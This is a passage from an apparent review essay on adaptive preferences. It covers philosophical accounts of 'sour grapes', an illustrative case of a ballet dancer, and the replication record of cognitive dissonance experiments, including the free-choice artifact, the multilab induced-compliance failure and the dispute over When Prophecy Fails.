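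Colburn's own account concerns how the preference came about. He defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to judge, if she reflected, that some of the things she might pursue are valuable, and her reflection must be free of influences that would prevent the decision from being hers.

One such influence, which he calls covert, can explain a person's commitment only while she is unaware of it. Suppose a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. Each person thinks she wants it because it is delicious. If she learns about the advertisements, she may still want it, but her desire then needs another explanation. Either she finds her own reasons for eating ice cream, or the desire becomes a craving that she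 disowns.

An unconscious cause does not by itself make a preference less autonomous. Hunger makes a person want food without any planning, but if she learns that she wants lunch because she is hungry, she can go on wanting it for that reason. The fox cannot do the same, because if he knew that he called the grapes sour only because he could not reach them, he could no longer explain his indifference by their sourness.

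Colburn can therefore say why sour grapes is worse than character planning without relying on Elster's leftover definition. The planner knows why her wants are changing. She may even go to someone skilled at changing people's desires without their noticing, as long as the decision to go was hers. But the account depends on its definition of autonomy, and Colburn admits that it will not persuade people who understand autonomy differently or do not think it important.

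### Does the adapting matter?

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no position on whether the preferences in the standard examples are bad, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. For example, if the servant's wish to serve is bad for her because it leaves her poor and dependent, the same wish is bad for an heiress who gave up a fortune to become a servant on a whim, even though the heiress had every option open and her wish is not adaptive.

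Anyone who still calls adaptive preferences irrational therefore has to find a fault in the adapting itself. Luc Bovens argued in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) that a character planner ends up with a coherent set of preferences and the fox does not. The fox may be incoherent because he now rejects this bunch while still believing that ripe grapes of its kind are worth having. But if he came to despise all grapes, his preferences would be coherent again and even less reasonable.

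In *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, Eftekhari (2021) looks instead at a person's reasons for preferring one thing to another, drawing on the philosopher Donald Davidson's work on practical reasoning. A criterial judgment compares options in a single respect, such as taste or price. A person's overall judgment about what to do can also depend on other things. A dieter may judge a dessert better in every particular respect and still refuse it, because she has a long-term plan and thinks of herself as disciplined.

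A person may reasonably take availability into account when deciding what to choose, and so buy one car because a better one has sold out, but the shortage should not change her opinion of either car. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* extends this to the importance of each criterion. Suppose a buyer cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior because she has a long commute. If the efficient car becomes unavailable, her commute is just as long, so the shortage gives her no reason to start caring more about the interior.

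Only some adaptive preferences involve this error, and Eftekhari calls those "prima facie" irrational, meaning irrational unless something else justifies them. This claim is weaker than Elster's, and it directly answers Dorsey's objection because the mistake is defined partly by the option's unavailability. Dorsey could reply that people make the same mistake whenever an irrelevant fact changes their opinion. A buyer who thinks less of an efficient car because her ex-husband drives one reasons equally badly, even though the car is available to her. If so, unavailability is one common source of a more general fault.

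### A dancer after an injury

Ana is a ballet dancer who injures her hip at 23. Her doctors tell her she will never dance professionally again. Two years later she is training as a physiotherapist and no longer wants a career on stage.

She could have arrived there through contempt. In that case she has come to think, without noticing the change, that ballet is vanity and her former colleagues are wasting their lives, although she has learned nothing new about ballet.

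A woman who wants to be a dancer might get rid of that desire deliberately. She sees that it is making her miserable, so she stays away from the theater for a year and concentrates on her new course until the desire goes. She still thinks that dancing is a splendid career.

Or the wish could have faded. She thought about dancing a little less each month, and one day she noticed that she no longer wanted it, though her opinion of ballet has not changed.

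None of the philosophers discusses Ana, so the verdicts below apply to her what they say about other cases.

| View | Contempt | Planning | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster | Irrational and not autonomous | Rational | Suspect, since it happened behind her back |
| Sen and Nussbaum | Her contentment does not show that she lost nothing | Same | Same |
| Khader | Not adaptive, if she can flourish as a physiotherapist | Same | Same |
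| Bruckner | Rational only if she would endorse it on reflection | Rational | Rational, if she would endorse it |
| Colburn | Not autonomous | Autonomous | Probably autonomous |
| Dorsey | Any fault lies elsewhere, perhaps in a false belief | No fault from adapting | No fault from adapting |
| Eftekhari | Irrational unless something else justifies it | Rational | Rational |

Elster and Colburn disagree about fading. Ana did not steer the process, so in Elster's terms it happened behind her back. But a friend could tell her, "You stopped wanting to dance because you couldn't", and she could agree without giving up anything else she believes. The explanation was hidden from her but did not have to be, so it was not covert in Colburn's sense. Colburn's verdict is more plausible, since people lose many old ambitions this way and few of them seem to have been victims of anything.

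Bruckner and Colburn would judge Ana's contempt for ballet differently. Suppose she thinks hard about ballet, rereads her old diaries and still concludes that it is vanity. By Bruckner's test, her preference is rational. Colburn would say that reflection has not made the preference hers if her injury explains the conclusion and she would have to drop her stated reason on learning this. If she learned of the injury's influence, gave up the contempt and kept physiotherapy because she likes her patients, both philosophers would approve.

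Ana's case is also more complicated than the car buyer's, because her body, her days and her friendships have all changed, while the buyer's commute is the same. If she loved ballet partly because it kept her among her friends, and they have since moved away, she has a good reason to rate it lower in that respect. To apply Eftekhari's test, an investigator would have to find out which of her old reasons for loving ballet the injury removed.

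Khader cares more about what Ana gave up than how she gave it up. Suppose no employer in her town will hire anyone with a limp, and she stops wanting paid work of any kind. All three of Khader's conditions may now hold, even if Ana stopped wanting it through calm and careful planning. Elster's contrast between planning and sour grapes would not reveal any problem, but Zimmerman's point about resignation to oppression would.

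The answer may also depend on when one asks. *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (Terlazzo, 2018) argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad for her from another, because some experiences transform her. Ana may be glad at 30 that she is indifferent to the stage, though the prospect would have horrified her at 22.

Suppose a rotten floorboard caused the fall, and the theater's owners say they owe her little because she no longer wants to dance. This is a bad argument in all three versions, for the reason in Elster's step 5. She lost the wish because she lost the career. The argument is just as bad if she planned the change and made no mistake, so Elster's conclusion about justice does not depend on his charge of irrationality. Breakey, who warmly defends this kind of adaptation, also warns against giving even the best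 adaptive preferences certain roles in political decisions.

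## Laboratory tests of cognitive dissonance and their replication

The philosophers' cases assume that people's preferences shift to fit what they have done or lost. Psychologists have tried to produce such shifts in the laboratory since the 1950s, mostly to test Festinger's theory that people change their minds to relieve the discomfort of conflicting thoughts. Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In a free-choice experiment, people rate some items, choose between some of them and rate them all again. In an induced-compliance experiment, researchers lead people to argue for a view they reject and then measure their attitude. Both seemed to produce these shifts for about fifty years. Then critics found a statistical flaw in the free-choice experiment, and a very large replication of induced compliance failed to show its best-known effect.

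### Brehm's free-choice experiment

Jack Brehm, a student of Festinger's, published the first free-choice experiment in 1956. He asked women students to rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a desk lamp. He then let each of them choose one of two products to keep, and asked them to rate the products again. The chosen product's rating tended to rise and the rejected one's to fall. Psychologists call this widening gap the spreading of alternatives.

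Festinger's theory explains this result. A student who chooses the toaster gives up the lamp's good points and accepts the toaster's faults, and she can resolve both conflicts by thinking better of the toaster and worse of the lamp. She would feel little conflict if she had always much preferred the toaster, so a hard choice should produce more spreading than an easy one, and it did. The drop in the rejected item's rating resembles sour grapes, except that she can't have the lamp because she gave it up.

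Later researchers repeated the experiment with posters, foods and jobs, and tried it on patients with amnesia, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. They kept finding the spread.

### How the gap can grow when no one changes their mind

*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) showed that the experiment would produce a spread even if people's preferences never changed.

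Suppose a man rates two posters 5 each. His settled likings are 5.5 for one and 4.5 for the other, but his ratings are rough. When he has to choose, he picks the poster he likes better 80 percent of the time. Later he rates both again, this time accurately. The chosen poster is now 1 point ahead of the rejected one in 80 percent of cases and 1 point behind in the other 20 percent, so the average gap is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, up from 0 before he chose. The experimenter sees the chosen poster rise on average from 5 to 5.3 and the rejected one fall from 5 to 4.7, and concludes that choosing changed his mind, even though his likings stayed the same.

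The man's choice revealed a preference that the first ratings had missed. When the experimenter sorted the posters into "chosen" and "rejected", the one the man already liked better went into the group whose ratings were about to rise. Chen and Risen prove that this happens whenever ratings reflect people's likings imperfectly and those likings at least partly guide their choices. Both conditions probably hold in any experiment with posters or toasters.

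The proof also covers items that start with different ratings. Suppose 100 people all rate poster A one point above poster B, but 75 of them actually like A better by 2 points and the other 25 like B better by 2 points. The average true gap is therefore 1 point in A's favor, which matches the ratings. Everyone chooses the poster they prefer and then rates both posters again, this time accurately. For the 75, the chosen poster goes from 1 point ahead to 2 points ahead, a spread of 1. For the 25, it goes from 1 point behind to 2 points ahead, a spread of 3. The average spread is 1.5, although nobody's liking has changed.

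Many experimenters, following Brehm, compared the choosers with a control group who rated everything twice and made no choice. They could not tell which item the control group would have chosen, so they measured how much the gap between the higher-rated and lower-rated items grew. They also excluded any chooser who had picked the lower-rated item, which removed about a quarter of the choosers on average. In the example, this removes the 25 people who prefer B, and the remaining choosers show a spread of 1. The control group still contains its own 25 people who prefer B, whose second ratings cancel out the others', so its spread is 0. Choosing appears to change the ratings only because the experimenter excluded people from one group and not the other.

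Chen and Risen's clearest real case is an experiment with children and monkeys by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007). The researchers found three items, A, B and C, that a child seemed to like equally, and let the child choose between A and B. If the child took A, they then offered a choice between B and C. Only 37 percent of these children took B, compared with 53 percent of children who had received A without choosing. Fixed tastes could explain the lower figure, even if rejecting B did not make the children like it less. A child who picks A over B probably prefers the items in the order ABC, ACB or CAB. C comes before B in two of these orders, so children with fixed tastes should take B only about a third of the time, close to the 37 percent observed.

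Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated the standard experiment. In each of 10,000 runs, ten simulated participants rated 80 items, made choices and rated the items again. Their preferences stayed fixed, but their ratings and choices included random error. The ratings of the chosen and rejected items still moved clearly apart after hard choices, though hardly at all after easy ones. Most of this spread came from a fall in the rejected item's rating when both items were attractive, and from a rise in the chosen item's rating when both were unattractive. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, because it holds that people need to justify rejecting something good or accepting something bad. The experiment can therefore produce this pattern, including apparent sour grapes, even when preferences have not changed.

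This also changes how to interpret some well-known extensions. Researchers had taken spreading in people with amnesia to show that dissonance works without any memory of the choice, but the artifact doesn't require memory either.

### Designs that remove the artifact

Chen and Risen's remedy is to have some participants choose last. In their first experiment, 80 people at the University of Chicago ranked fifteen art prints. Half of them then chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth, and ranked all fifteen again. The other half ranked the prints twice before making that choice. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places between rankings in the first group and 1.75 in the second. The choice cannot have caused the movement in the second group, because those participants had not yet made it. The difference between the groups could easily have arisen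 by chance.

An experimenter who did not know the second group's later choices would have reported dissonance from the same data. The first group's spread was reliably above zero, and it was also reliably larger than the control group's once Chen and Risen dropped the people who chose their ninth-ranked print.

The choice may have meant too little, since each person made twelve choices and expected to take home only one poster. In the second experiment, 100 people knew that they would get the print they chose. The spread was 1.94 places for those who chose between the rankings and 0.94 for those who chose last, so about half of the apparent effect was artifact. The remaining difference of one place, a *d* of about 0.4, was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

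Another remedy is to make the choice uninformative. Sharot and colleagues told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations that would appear on a screen for two thousandths of a second. The screen actually showed only strings of nonsense letters, so nobody's tastes could have affected the choice. Participants later gave higher ratings to the places they thought they had chosen, but not to places that a computer had chosen for them.

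In a choice-blindness experiment, the artifact would push ratings in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. The researcher asks people which of two faces they find more attractive, then secretly hands them the other one as if they had chosen it. Many people do not notice. Johansson (2013) found that people were later more likely to choose the faces they had originally rejected, and rated them as more attractive. If the ratings had only reflected existing preferences, they should have moved toward the faces people had actually picked.

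Alós-Ferrer and colleagues avoided a direct choice between two items with the same rating by pairing one with something better and the other with something worse. People usually rejected the first item and chose the second. Izuma and Murayama point out that the artifact can return if the researchers discard people who made unexpected choices. An analysis that kept everyone still found a change but could not measure its size, because it counted some rejected items as chosen.

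None of these remedies is guaranteed to work. The choose-last design works only if people's choices are about as noisy at the end as in the middle. Sharot's group later used this design to test whether the effect of a choice lasts three years. The control participants made their choices three years after their first ratings, and Izuma and Murayama object that no one knows how much noisier choices become over that time.

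### What the corrected experiments found

Izuma and Murayama pooled four corrected studies and got a *d* of 0.26 (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected experiments. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and got a *d* of 0.40 (interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that publication bias had produced the result.

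This pooled estimate is the best evidence that choosing something makes people like it more, but it has weaknesses. The studies averaged about 51 people. Splitting 51 people into two groups gives only about a 30 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.40, although designs that measure the same person under both conditions have a better chance. With studies this small, it is hard to rule out that some that found no effect are missing, even when statistical checks find no sign of it. Pooling also does not fix a control condition that removes only part of the artifact.

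Some experiments have found that people's choices did not change their preferences. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* reports one in which participants compared the items explicitly. *Does choice change preferences?* describes a large preregistered online experiment in which people chose between lotteries for real money. The initial choices were effectively randomized without deception, and choosing a lottery did not make people prefer it. But according to *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, a large number of experiments have shown that choices change preferences.

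These results may be compatible, because a lottery with stated odds and prizes leaves little to reinterpret, while a poster or a holiday has many features, and people can decide to care more about some than others. A good test would randomize first choices between posters as strictly as first choices between lotteries.

Even a real change in preference after choosing need not come from dissonance. Someone choosing between two posters may look closely enough to notice things she missed when rating fifteen of them. Chen and Risen mention self-perception and drifting tastes as other possibilities. The corrected designs distinguish preferences changed by choosing from those revealed by it, but they do not measure discomfort.

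### Arguing for a view one rejects

The best-known dissonance experiment is Festinger and Carlsmith's from 1959. Students spent an hour putting spools on trays and turning pegs. The experimenter then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the task was enjoyable. Later, all the students rated how enjoyable the task had been, from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had not lied, −0.05 among those paid $20, and +1.35 among those paid $1, with 20 students in each group.

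Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie but $1 was not, so the students who got $1 justified the lie by persuading themselves that the task was not so bad. If rewards strengthened attitudes, the $20 group would have changed most. The result could also have other explanations, for example that such a large payment may have made people suspicious.

Researchers later varied whether participants had a choice, instead of how much money they received. They usually tell students that the university is considering raising tuition fees and ask them to write arguments in favor. They remind some students that they are free to refuse, and instruct the others to write. Students in the first group cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should feel more dissonance and become more favorable to higher fees. Researchers have also given this essay task to a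 language model.

An earlier meta-analysis estimated the effect of induced compliance at *d* = 0.81, the largest of any dissonance method. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) set out to check this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They chose a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, in which students who opposed a campus alcohol ban wrote essays for or against it. The original experiment had only ten people in each group and found a very large effect, *d* = 2.40.

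### The test in 39 laboratories

The researchers recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries for the replication. They preregistered their design and analyses, and reviewers approved the plan before data collection began. The policy was almost always a rise in tuition fees. In 37 laboratories, students gave their opinion of it at least a week before the experiment, so the researchers could measure changes in opinion directly.

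Each student sat at a computer and read that a committee wanted arguments in favor of the policy. Some had to tell the experimenter whether they were willing to write, and signed a form that made clear their reward did not depend on it. Others were just told to begin. Vaidis and colleagues added a third group, who were free to refuse but wrote suggestions of other topics for a future committee to look into, a task that conflicts with nobody's opinions. The experimenter did not know which essay the students with a choice would write, and so was less likely to steer them.

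The averages after exclusions were as follows.

| | In favor of the policy, free to refuse | In favor of the policy, told to write | Neutral topic, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since the earlier survey | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
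| Felt conflicted (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The choice manipulation worked, as students who could refuse felt much freer (*d* = 0.77), but it made no detectable difference to their attitudes. The effect on support for the policy was *d* = −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04. The effect on change since the earlier survey was 0.02, with an upper bound of about 0.11. The team had planned for a small effect of 0.20 and had far more participants than they needed to detect it. Results did not differ reliably between laboratories, so the effect does not seem to have been present in some of them and lost in the average.

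Students who wrote in favor of the policy, and could have refused, were modestly more favorable to it afterwards than students who wrote on a neutral topic (*d* = 0.26), and their attitudes had changed modestly more (*d* = 0.31). The neutral group also moved up by 0.47 points, perhaps because students who start near the bottom of a scale can mostly only move up. Writing the arguments added about half a point to that rise on a nine-point scale, and the average writer was still firmly against the policy.

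Dissonance could explain that half point, but so could two processes that require no discomfort. Students may have inferred from their own arguments that they did not mind the policy so much, as Bem's self-perception theory proposes, or they may have thought of a good argument and found it convincing. Students who argued against their own view felt more conflicted than the neutral group (*d* = 0.58), which Vaidis and colleagues count as evidence against self-perception.

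But this only shows that discomfort was present. Among students who could refuse, those who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favorable to the policy, and adjusting for discomfort widened the gap between the essay groups. If discomfort had changed their minds, one would expect the opposite. These results don't settle the matter, because the students who hated the policy the most probably felt more discomfort and changed their minds less. Students who had already changed their minds may also have remembered the writing as less unpleasant.

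### Objections and replies

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who have long defended the theory, pointed to the 4.44 in the table. Students whom the experimenter simply told to write still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. If they felt fairly free, they too may have felt dissonance and changed their attitudes, which would explain why the two groups look alike.

Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, suggest that laboratories and consent procedures have changed over the decades. They reanalyzed the data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of what the experimenter had said. Students who wrote in favor of the policy became more favorable to it only if they reported a high degree of freedom.

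Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. Nine earlier studies had reported an even stronger feeling of freedom among students without a choice, and the researchers had interpreted all nine as support for the theory. The replication team also noted that psychologists disagree about how freedom affects dissonance. If any reasonable amount of it is enough for dissonance, the Harmon-Joneses' explanation makes sense. If more freedom means more change, as Pauer and colleagues' analysis assumes, then a two-point difference in felt freedom should have produced at least some difference in attitudes.

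Pauer and colleagues' finding has a further problem, similar to the one in Brehm's experiment. Students were randomly assigned to have a choice or not, but how free they felt was their own report. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free when writing the essay and also be less likely to change their mind. Comparing students by how free they said they felt would then produce the reported pattern even if feeling free had no effect. Sleegers and colleagues add that the relationship was reversed among students who wrote neutral essays, which dissonance theory does not explain.

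The Harmon-Joneses also wondered whether students had blamed their unease on the pandemic, whether the essays were too long, and whether a short unrelated task at the start had weakened the effect. Sleegers and colleagues reply that blaming the pandemic should also have removed the difference between the two kinds of essay, but the difference remained. This reply works only if dissonance caused that difference, which is uncertain. Their answer about the unrelated task is stronger: people are nearly always doing something before they face a conflict, so an effect that a short task can abolish would seldom occur in ordinary life.

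Another commentary, by Cyrus-Lai, Tierney and Uhlmann, offers the defenders little support. They report that the results of failed replications usually vary little from one site to another, which counts against blaming the setting, and that a research team's publication record does not predict whether it will reproduce a result.

Sleegers and colleagues also examined the studies that the replication contradicts, 104 induced-compliance experiments that used the essay and varied people's choice. The average group had about 17 people and the median group 13 or 14. None of the studies was preregistered. Researchers need 86 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology, which they take to be a *d* of 0.43. None of the earlier studies had that many, though one from 2015 had 70. With 13 or 14 people in each group, the chance is about one in five,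 and the groups have to differ by a *d* of nearly 0.8 for the result to be statistically significant. If journals mostly printed significant results, an average effect of 0.81 is roughly what one would expect, whatever the true effect was.

Some of the older induced-compliance studies may also have had a selection problem, although Chen and Risen had thought the method safe from their criticism because everyone agrees to write the essay. Vaidis and colleagues note that researchers traditionally excluded students who refused or who included arguments for their own side, sometimes about 20 percent of those asked to argue against their view. The most stubborn opponents are the most likely to be excluded, which leaves students who are easier to persuade. The replication's main analysis included the students who would traditionally have been excluded, and leaving them out did not restore the effect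 of choice.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, gave dissonance theory a famous case from outside the laboratory. It describes the followers of Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who predicted that a flood would strike on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue the believers. The psychologists and their assistants joined the group under false pretenses. In their account, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, Martin recast the failure as a success by announcing that the group's faith had saved the world, and members who had avoided publicity began to look for converts. They argued that winning converts helped to quiet the members' doubts.

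Thomas Kelly disputed nearly all of this in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), using newly available archival papers. He reports that the group was looking for converts well before the date, that Martin recanted, and that the group soon broke up and stopped recruiting. He also reports that the researchers interfered with the group, for example by inventing psychic messages. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted that he had helped bring about the climax. Kelly concludes that Riecken and his coauthors knew their central claims were false.

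One can defend the book on narrower grounds. Festinger never claimed that every disappointed believer would keep believing. The book reports that members who faced the failure alone mostly lost their faith, and that those who kept it needed the company of other believers. Martin went on reporting messages from space beings for decades under the name Sister Thedra, so she clearly kept her wider beliefs, whatever she withdrew in 1954. The theory also never depended on this one small group.

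These points help the theory more than they help the book. The book's main evidence compares the group's behavior before and after the failure, and early recruiting would undermine that comparison. If the believers needed company to keep their faith, the people in the group who worked for Festinger may also have helped them keep it. I would not rely on the case as evidence of how people respond to failure.

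### What is left of the theory

There is good evidence from thousands of students that acting against one's opinions is uncomfortable. People's views also move slightly toward a position they have argued for. Choosing something probably makes people like it a little more, at least when the choice is a matter of taste. These results fit Festinger's original idea, that inconsistency itself bothers people, better than later versions that required people to have acted freely.

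The claim that people change their attitudes only when they feel free to refuse has lost most of its support. In the earlier example, that claim implied that a student whose parents made her take mathematics would revise her goal less than one who chose to take it. The essay evidence suggests that both would revise their goals by about the same amount.

It is also unproven that discomfort causes the change. Much of the classic evidence comes from experiments in which people changed their attitudes less when they were given another explanation for their unease, or another way to feel good about themselves. Zanna and Cooper's 1974 experiment, the standard example of the first kind, had ten people in each group. One of Steele and Liu's 1983 experiments, which tested whether affirming one's values removes the need to change one's attitude, had six in each group. These studies most need repeating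 on a large scale, because they distinguish dissonance from explanations that don't involve it.

All these participants had given something up or argued for something they did not believe. None had tried hard for something and failed to get it, so an effect of 0.3 or 0.4 is a poor guide to how much a disappointed student would reinterpret a goal.

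## Experiments on goals that people missed or could not reach

Other researchers have come closer to the fable by telling people that they did badly, or that something they want is unlikely to happen, and then asking what they think of the goal. Most people then rate the goal lower, aim lower next time or try less hard. Under some conditions, though, they want it more or spend more on getting it.

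### A practice test with false results

The false-feedback study in Scientific American is by Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent, who published it in 2020 to test two proverbs against each other. If the grass is always greener on the other side, people who fail a practice test should look forward to a later success more than people who did well, but if they resemble the fox who called the grapes sour, they should look forward to it less. Their abstract, reprinted in Pedersen's *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (2020), covers six experiments with 1,304 people in Norway and the United States. In five of them, the researchers randomly gave people good or poor feedback on a practice trial of a cognitive test. In the other, the feedback was about their academic performance.

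The results supported the sour grapes explanation. Bad news lowered the happiness people predicted they would feel after a top score, but not the happiness they felt when they got one. In the last experiment, bad news also lowered the pride and gratitude people predicted. Two of the six experiments were preregistered replications.

Neither the abstract nor the team's account in Scientific American gives the size of the difference, but the sample sizes allow a rough guess. Six experiments with 1,304 people average about 109 in each of two groups, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.38. If the true effect were much smaller, the team would have been lucky to find it repeatedly.

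People high in achievement motivation were the main exception. They predicted, correctly, that a big improvement would make them happy. In an interview with Folkestad (2017), *Why do we give up so easily?*, about an earlier version of the research with 700 participants, Sjåstad said that these people still thought a top score would be great even after a "resounding failure". The researchers could not assign achievement motivation at random, so something else may explain the difference. Ambitious people may have been more confident of doing better next time, in which case the goal did not look out of reach to them.

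### Evidence that people were protecting themselves

Sjåstad and his coauthors think that people lowered their forecasts to protect themselves. A student who hears that she is in the bottom 20 percent can accept that she is bad at something important, or she can decide that it is unimportant. Participants who received poor feedback tended to decide that it was unimportant, saying that their performance had little to do with who they were or with their future success.

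The team used mediation analysis to link this denial to the forecasts. It checks whether the feedback changed how relevant people thought the test was, and whether, among people given the same feedback, those who thought the test less relevant also predicted less happiness. The result fits self-protection, but the researchers randomized only the feedback, so someone who was merely discouraged might give low answers to both questions without either answer causing the other.

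People stopped denying the test's relevance once they had a top score. Sjåstad takes this as a sign that they had known it was relevant all along. But a top score also gives people a motive to think the test is important. They may have rated it too low after failing or too high after succeeding, and the experiment cannot show which rating was sincere.

*How Current Failures Affect Evaluations of Future Goals* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an additional survey in which 100 people judged how test-takers would feel. The respondents expected someone who improved from a poor result to an excellent one to be happier than someone who did well throughout. Bem's self-perception theory holds that people infer their own attitudes much as an informed observer would. But the people with the poor result tended to judge in the opposite direction from these observers, so they were probably not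 just drawing the conclusion an observer would draw from the facts.

### A changed goal or a wrong forecast

Predicting how happy a result would make you is not quite the same as saying how much you want it. At least three explanations fit the finding that people who received bad news predicted less happiness than others did, but then felt just as happy.

In the first story, the student really did come to care less about a top score, and getting one revived her interest. This is devaluation followed by the quick reversal that Breakey describes when a lost thing becomes available again.

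In the second, she wanted the score as much as ever but misjudged how it would make her feel. People usually expect good and bad events to affect them more than they do, an error called impact bias. Sjåstad presents his result as an exception, in which people underestimated how much an event would affect them. A bad forecast alone would not be a reinterpretation of the goal, but it could have the same practical effect if it led her not to try again.

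In the third, she still thought less of the test, but surprise at her score made up the difference in happiness. Suppose her happiness is the sum of what the score is worth to her and how much it surprises her. To use invented numbers, a student who heard good news gets 7 for worth and 1 for surprise, a total of 8. A student who heard bad news and devalued the test gets 5 for worth and 3 for surprise, also a total of 8. They report the same happiness, but the second student still values the test less.

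An experimenter could separate some of these by telling half of the people with poor feedback, just before the real test, that a computer had mixed up the practice scores and that they had probably done well. If their forecasts recovered at once, the forecasts must have depended on what people thought they could get. A top score would then surprise them less, so the experimenter could see whether they were still as happy as the others. The experimenter could also ask people to spend their own time on a retake, since the published comparison relies on ratings.

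Comparing people who got good feedback with people who got poor feedback does not show which group's desire for a top score changed. Good feedback may have made people more eager for a top score, while poor feedback had no effect. A third group with average results would be needed to find out.

### Replication by other researchers

There is no known direct replication by another laboratory. Sjåstad's list of *Publications*, which runs to 2026, includes no later study of the effect. In the closest independent test, Wang and colleagues studied a similar question with different tasks and got mixed results.

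In the first study by Wang and colleagues, 350 people took what the researchers called a fun quiz. In one half they estimated weights, such as that of a whale in a picture, and in the other they estimated quantities, such as the number of leaves. Each person was told at random that they had done well or badly on each half. People told they had done well on one half and badly on the other predicted that a future high score would make them happier on the half they had failed. Wang and colleagues interpreted this as the opposite of sour grapes, a wish to rise to the challenge. A simpler explanation may be that someone who already has a high score in weights gains little from another, while a high score in quantities would be new. The analysis also compared each person's two forecasts, so it does not show whether people who failed both halves looked forward to success less than people who passed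 both.

The second study, with 407 people, is closer to the original. The researchers told half of the participants that the quiz was a fun test of intuition, and the other half that it measured intelligence and predicted success and happiness in life. They then told each participant that they had scored in the top 15 percent, in the middle or in the bottom 15 percent, and asked how happy they would be to reach the top 10 percent a month later.

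When the quiz supposedly measured intelligence, people who got worse feedback predicted less happiness. The reported effect of −0.236 seems to be a standardized coefficient. If so, the top and bottom groups differed by a *d* of about 0.6, the closest available figure to an effect size for sour grapes after a failure. About 60 percent of the effect remained after the researchers controlled for mood and self-esteem, so feeling bad did not fully explain the lower forecasts.

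When the quiz was only for fun, the feedback had no reliable effect on forecasts. Wang and colleagues write that people with poor feedback predicted slightly more happiness than people with good feedback, but the averages they report show the opposite: 8.98 out of 10 after good feedback, 9.07 after average feedback and 8.53 after poor feedback. These averages don't support the idea that poor feedback made people want to rise to the challenge. They weakly suggest that bad news lowers forecasts more than good news raises them, because forecasts after average feedback were close to those after good feedback.

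The claim that a threat to self-esteem triggers sour grapes is also less secure than it looks. An effect that is reliable in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ. The researchers compared the two versions of the quiz directly and found that the link from feedback to mood differed reliably, but the direct link from feedback to predicted happiness did not. They also never gave anyone a real top score, so the other half of the original finding, that people turn out happier than they expected, remains untested outside Sjåstad's team.

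### Outcomes that were never up to the participants

The fox failed at something he attempted himself, but people also face outcomes that depend on others, such as elections and price rises. They may adjust their attitudes before those outcomes arrive. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, predicted that people would come to like whatever they thought was likely to happen, including things they had opposed. A "sweet lemon", the counterpart of sour grapes, is an unwanted outcome that begins to look better as it becomes harder to avoid.

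Earlier researchers had mostly found only correlations. In one survey about the 1980 presidential election, people who liked Reagan or Carter more also tended to think he was more likely to win (a correlation of 0.51). They may have adjusted their liking to the odds, or they may have expected what they hoped for.

Just before the 2000 US presidential election, Kay and colleagues gave 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans a survey that made either Bush or Gore seem more likely to win, and asked how desirable each outcome would be. Democrats and Republicans rated each candidate, including the one they opposed, as more desirable when he seemed more likely to win and less desirable when he seemed more likely to lose. Nonpartisans did not show this pattern.

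The nonpartisans' results go against a rival explanation held by some researchers, that voters join a bandwagon because a candidate's lead shows them that many others like him. If that were the cause, people with no strong opinion should have been the easiest to sway, and they were not. The partisans' results also go against the idea that people dread a bad event more as it approaches, since a Democrat who dreaded a Bush presidency should then have rated it worse as it became more likely.

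In the second study, 203 students rated a large or small rise or cut in tuition fees that had a low, medium or high chance of happening. They rated both rises and cuts as more desirable when they were more likely, but only under conditions that made the outcome matter to them. Similarly, in an earlier experiment by Pyszczynski (1982), people who thought they had little chance of winning a lottery rated a large prize as less attractive but did not change their view of a small one. McGuire and McGuire (1991) looked for such changes with events such as higher ticket prices for major sports and found none, perhaps because students did not care enough about them.

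These studies are evidence that people also rationalize outcomes they did not cause, since nobody in them was responsible for the outcome and most had nothing to regret. But the studies are small by current standards. The tuition study had twelve combinations of size, direction and likelihood, so if each student rated only one, there were about 17 students per combination. Party membership was also not randomly assigned. And students who hear that a big fee increase is very likely may infer that the university badly needs the money, which is learning rather than rationalization.

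### Aiming lower next time

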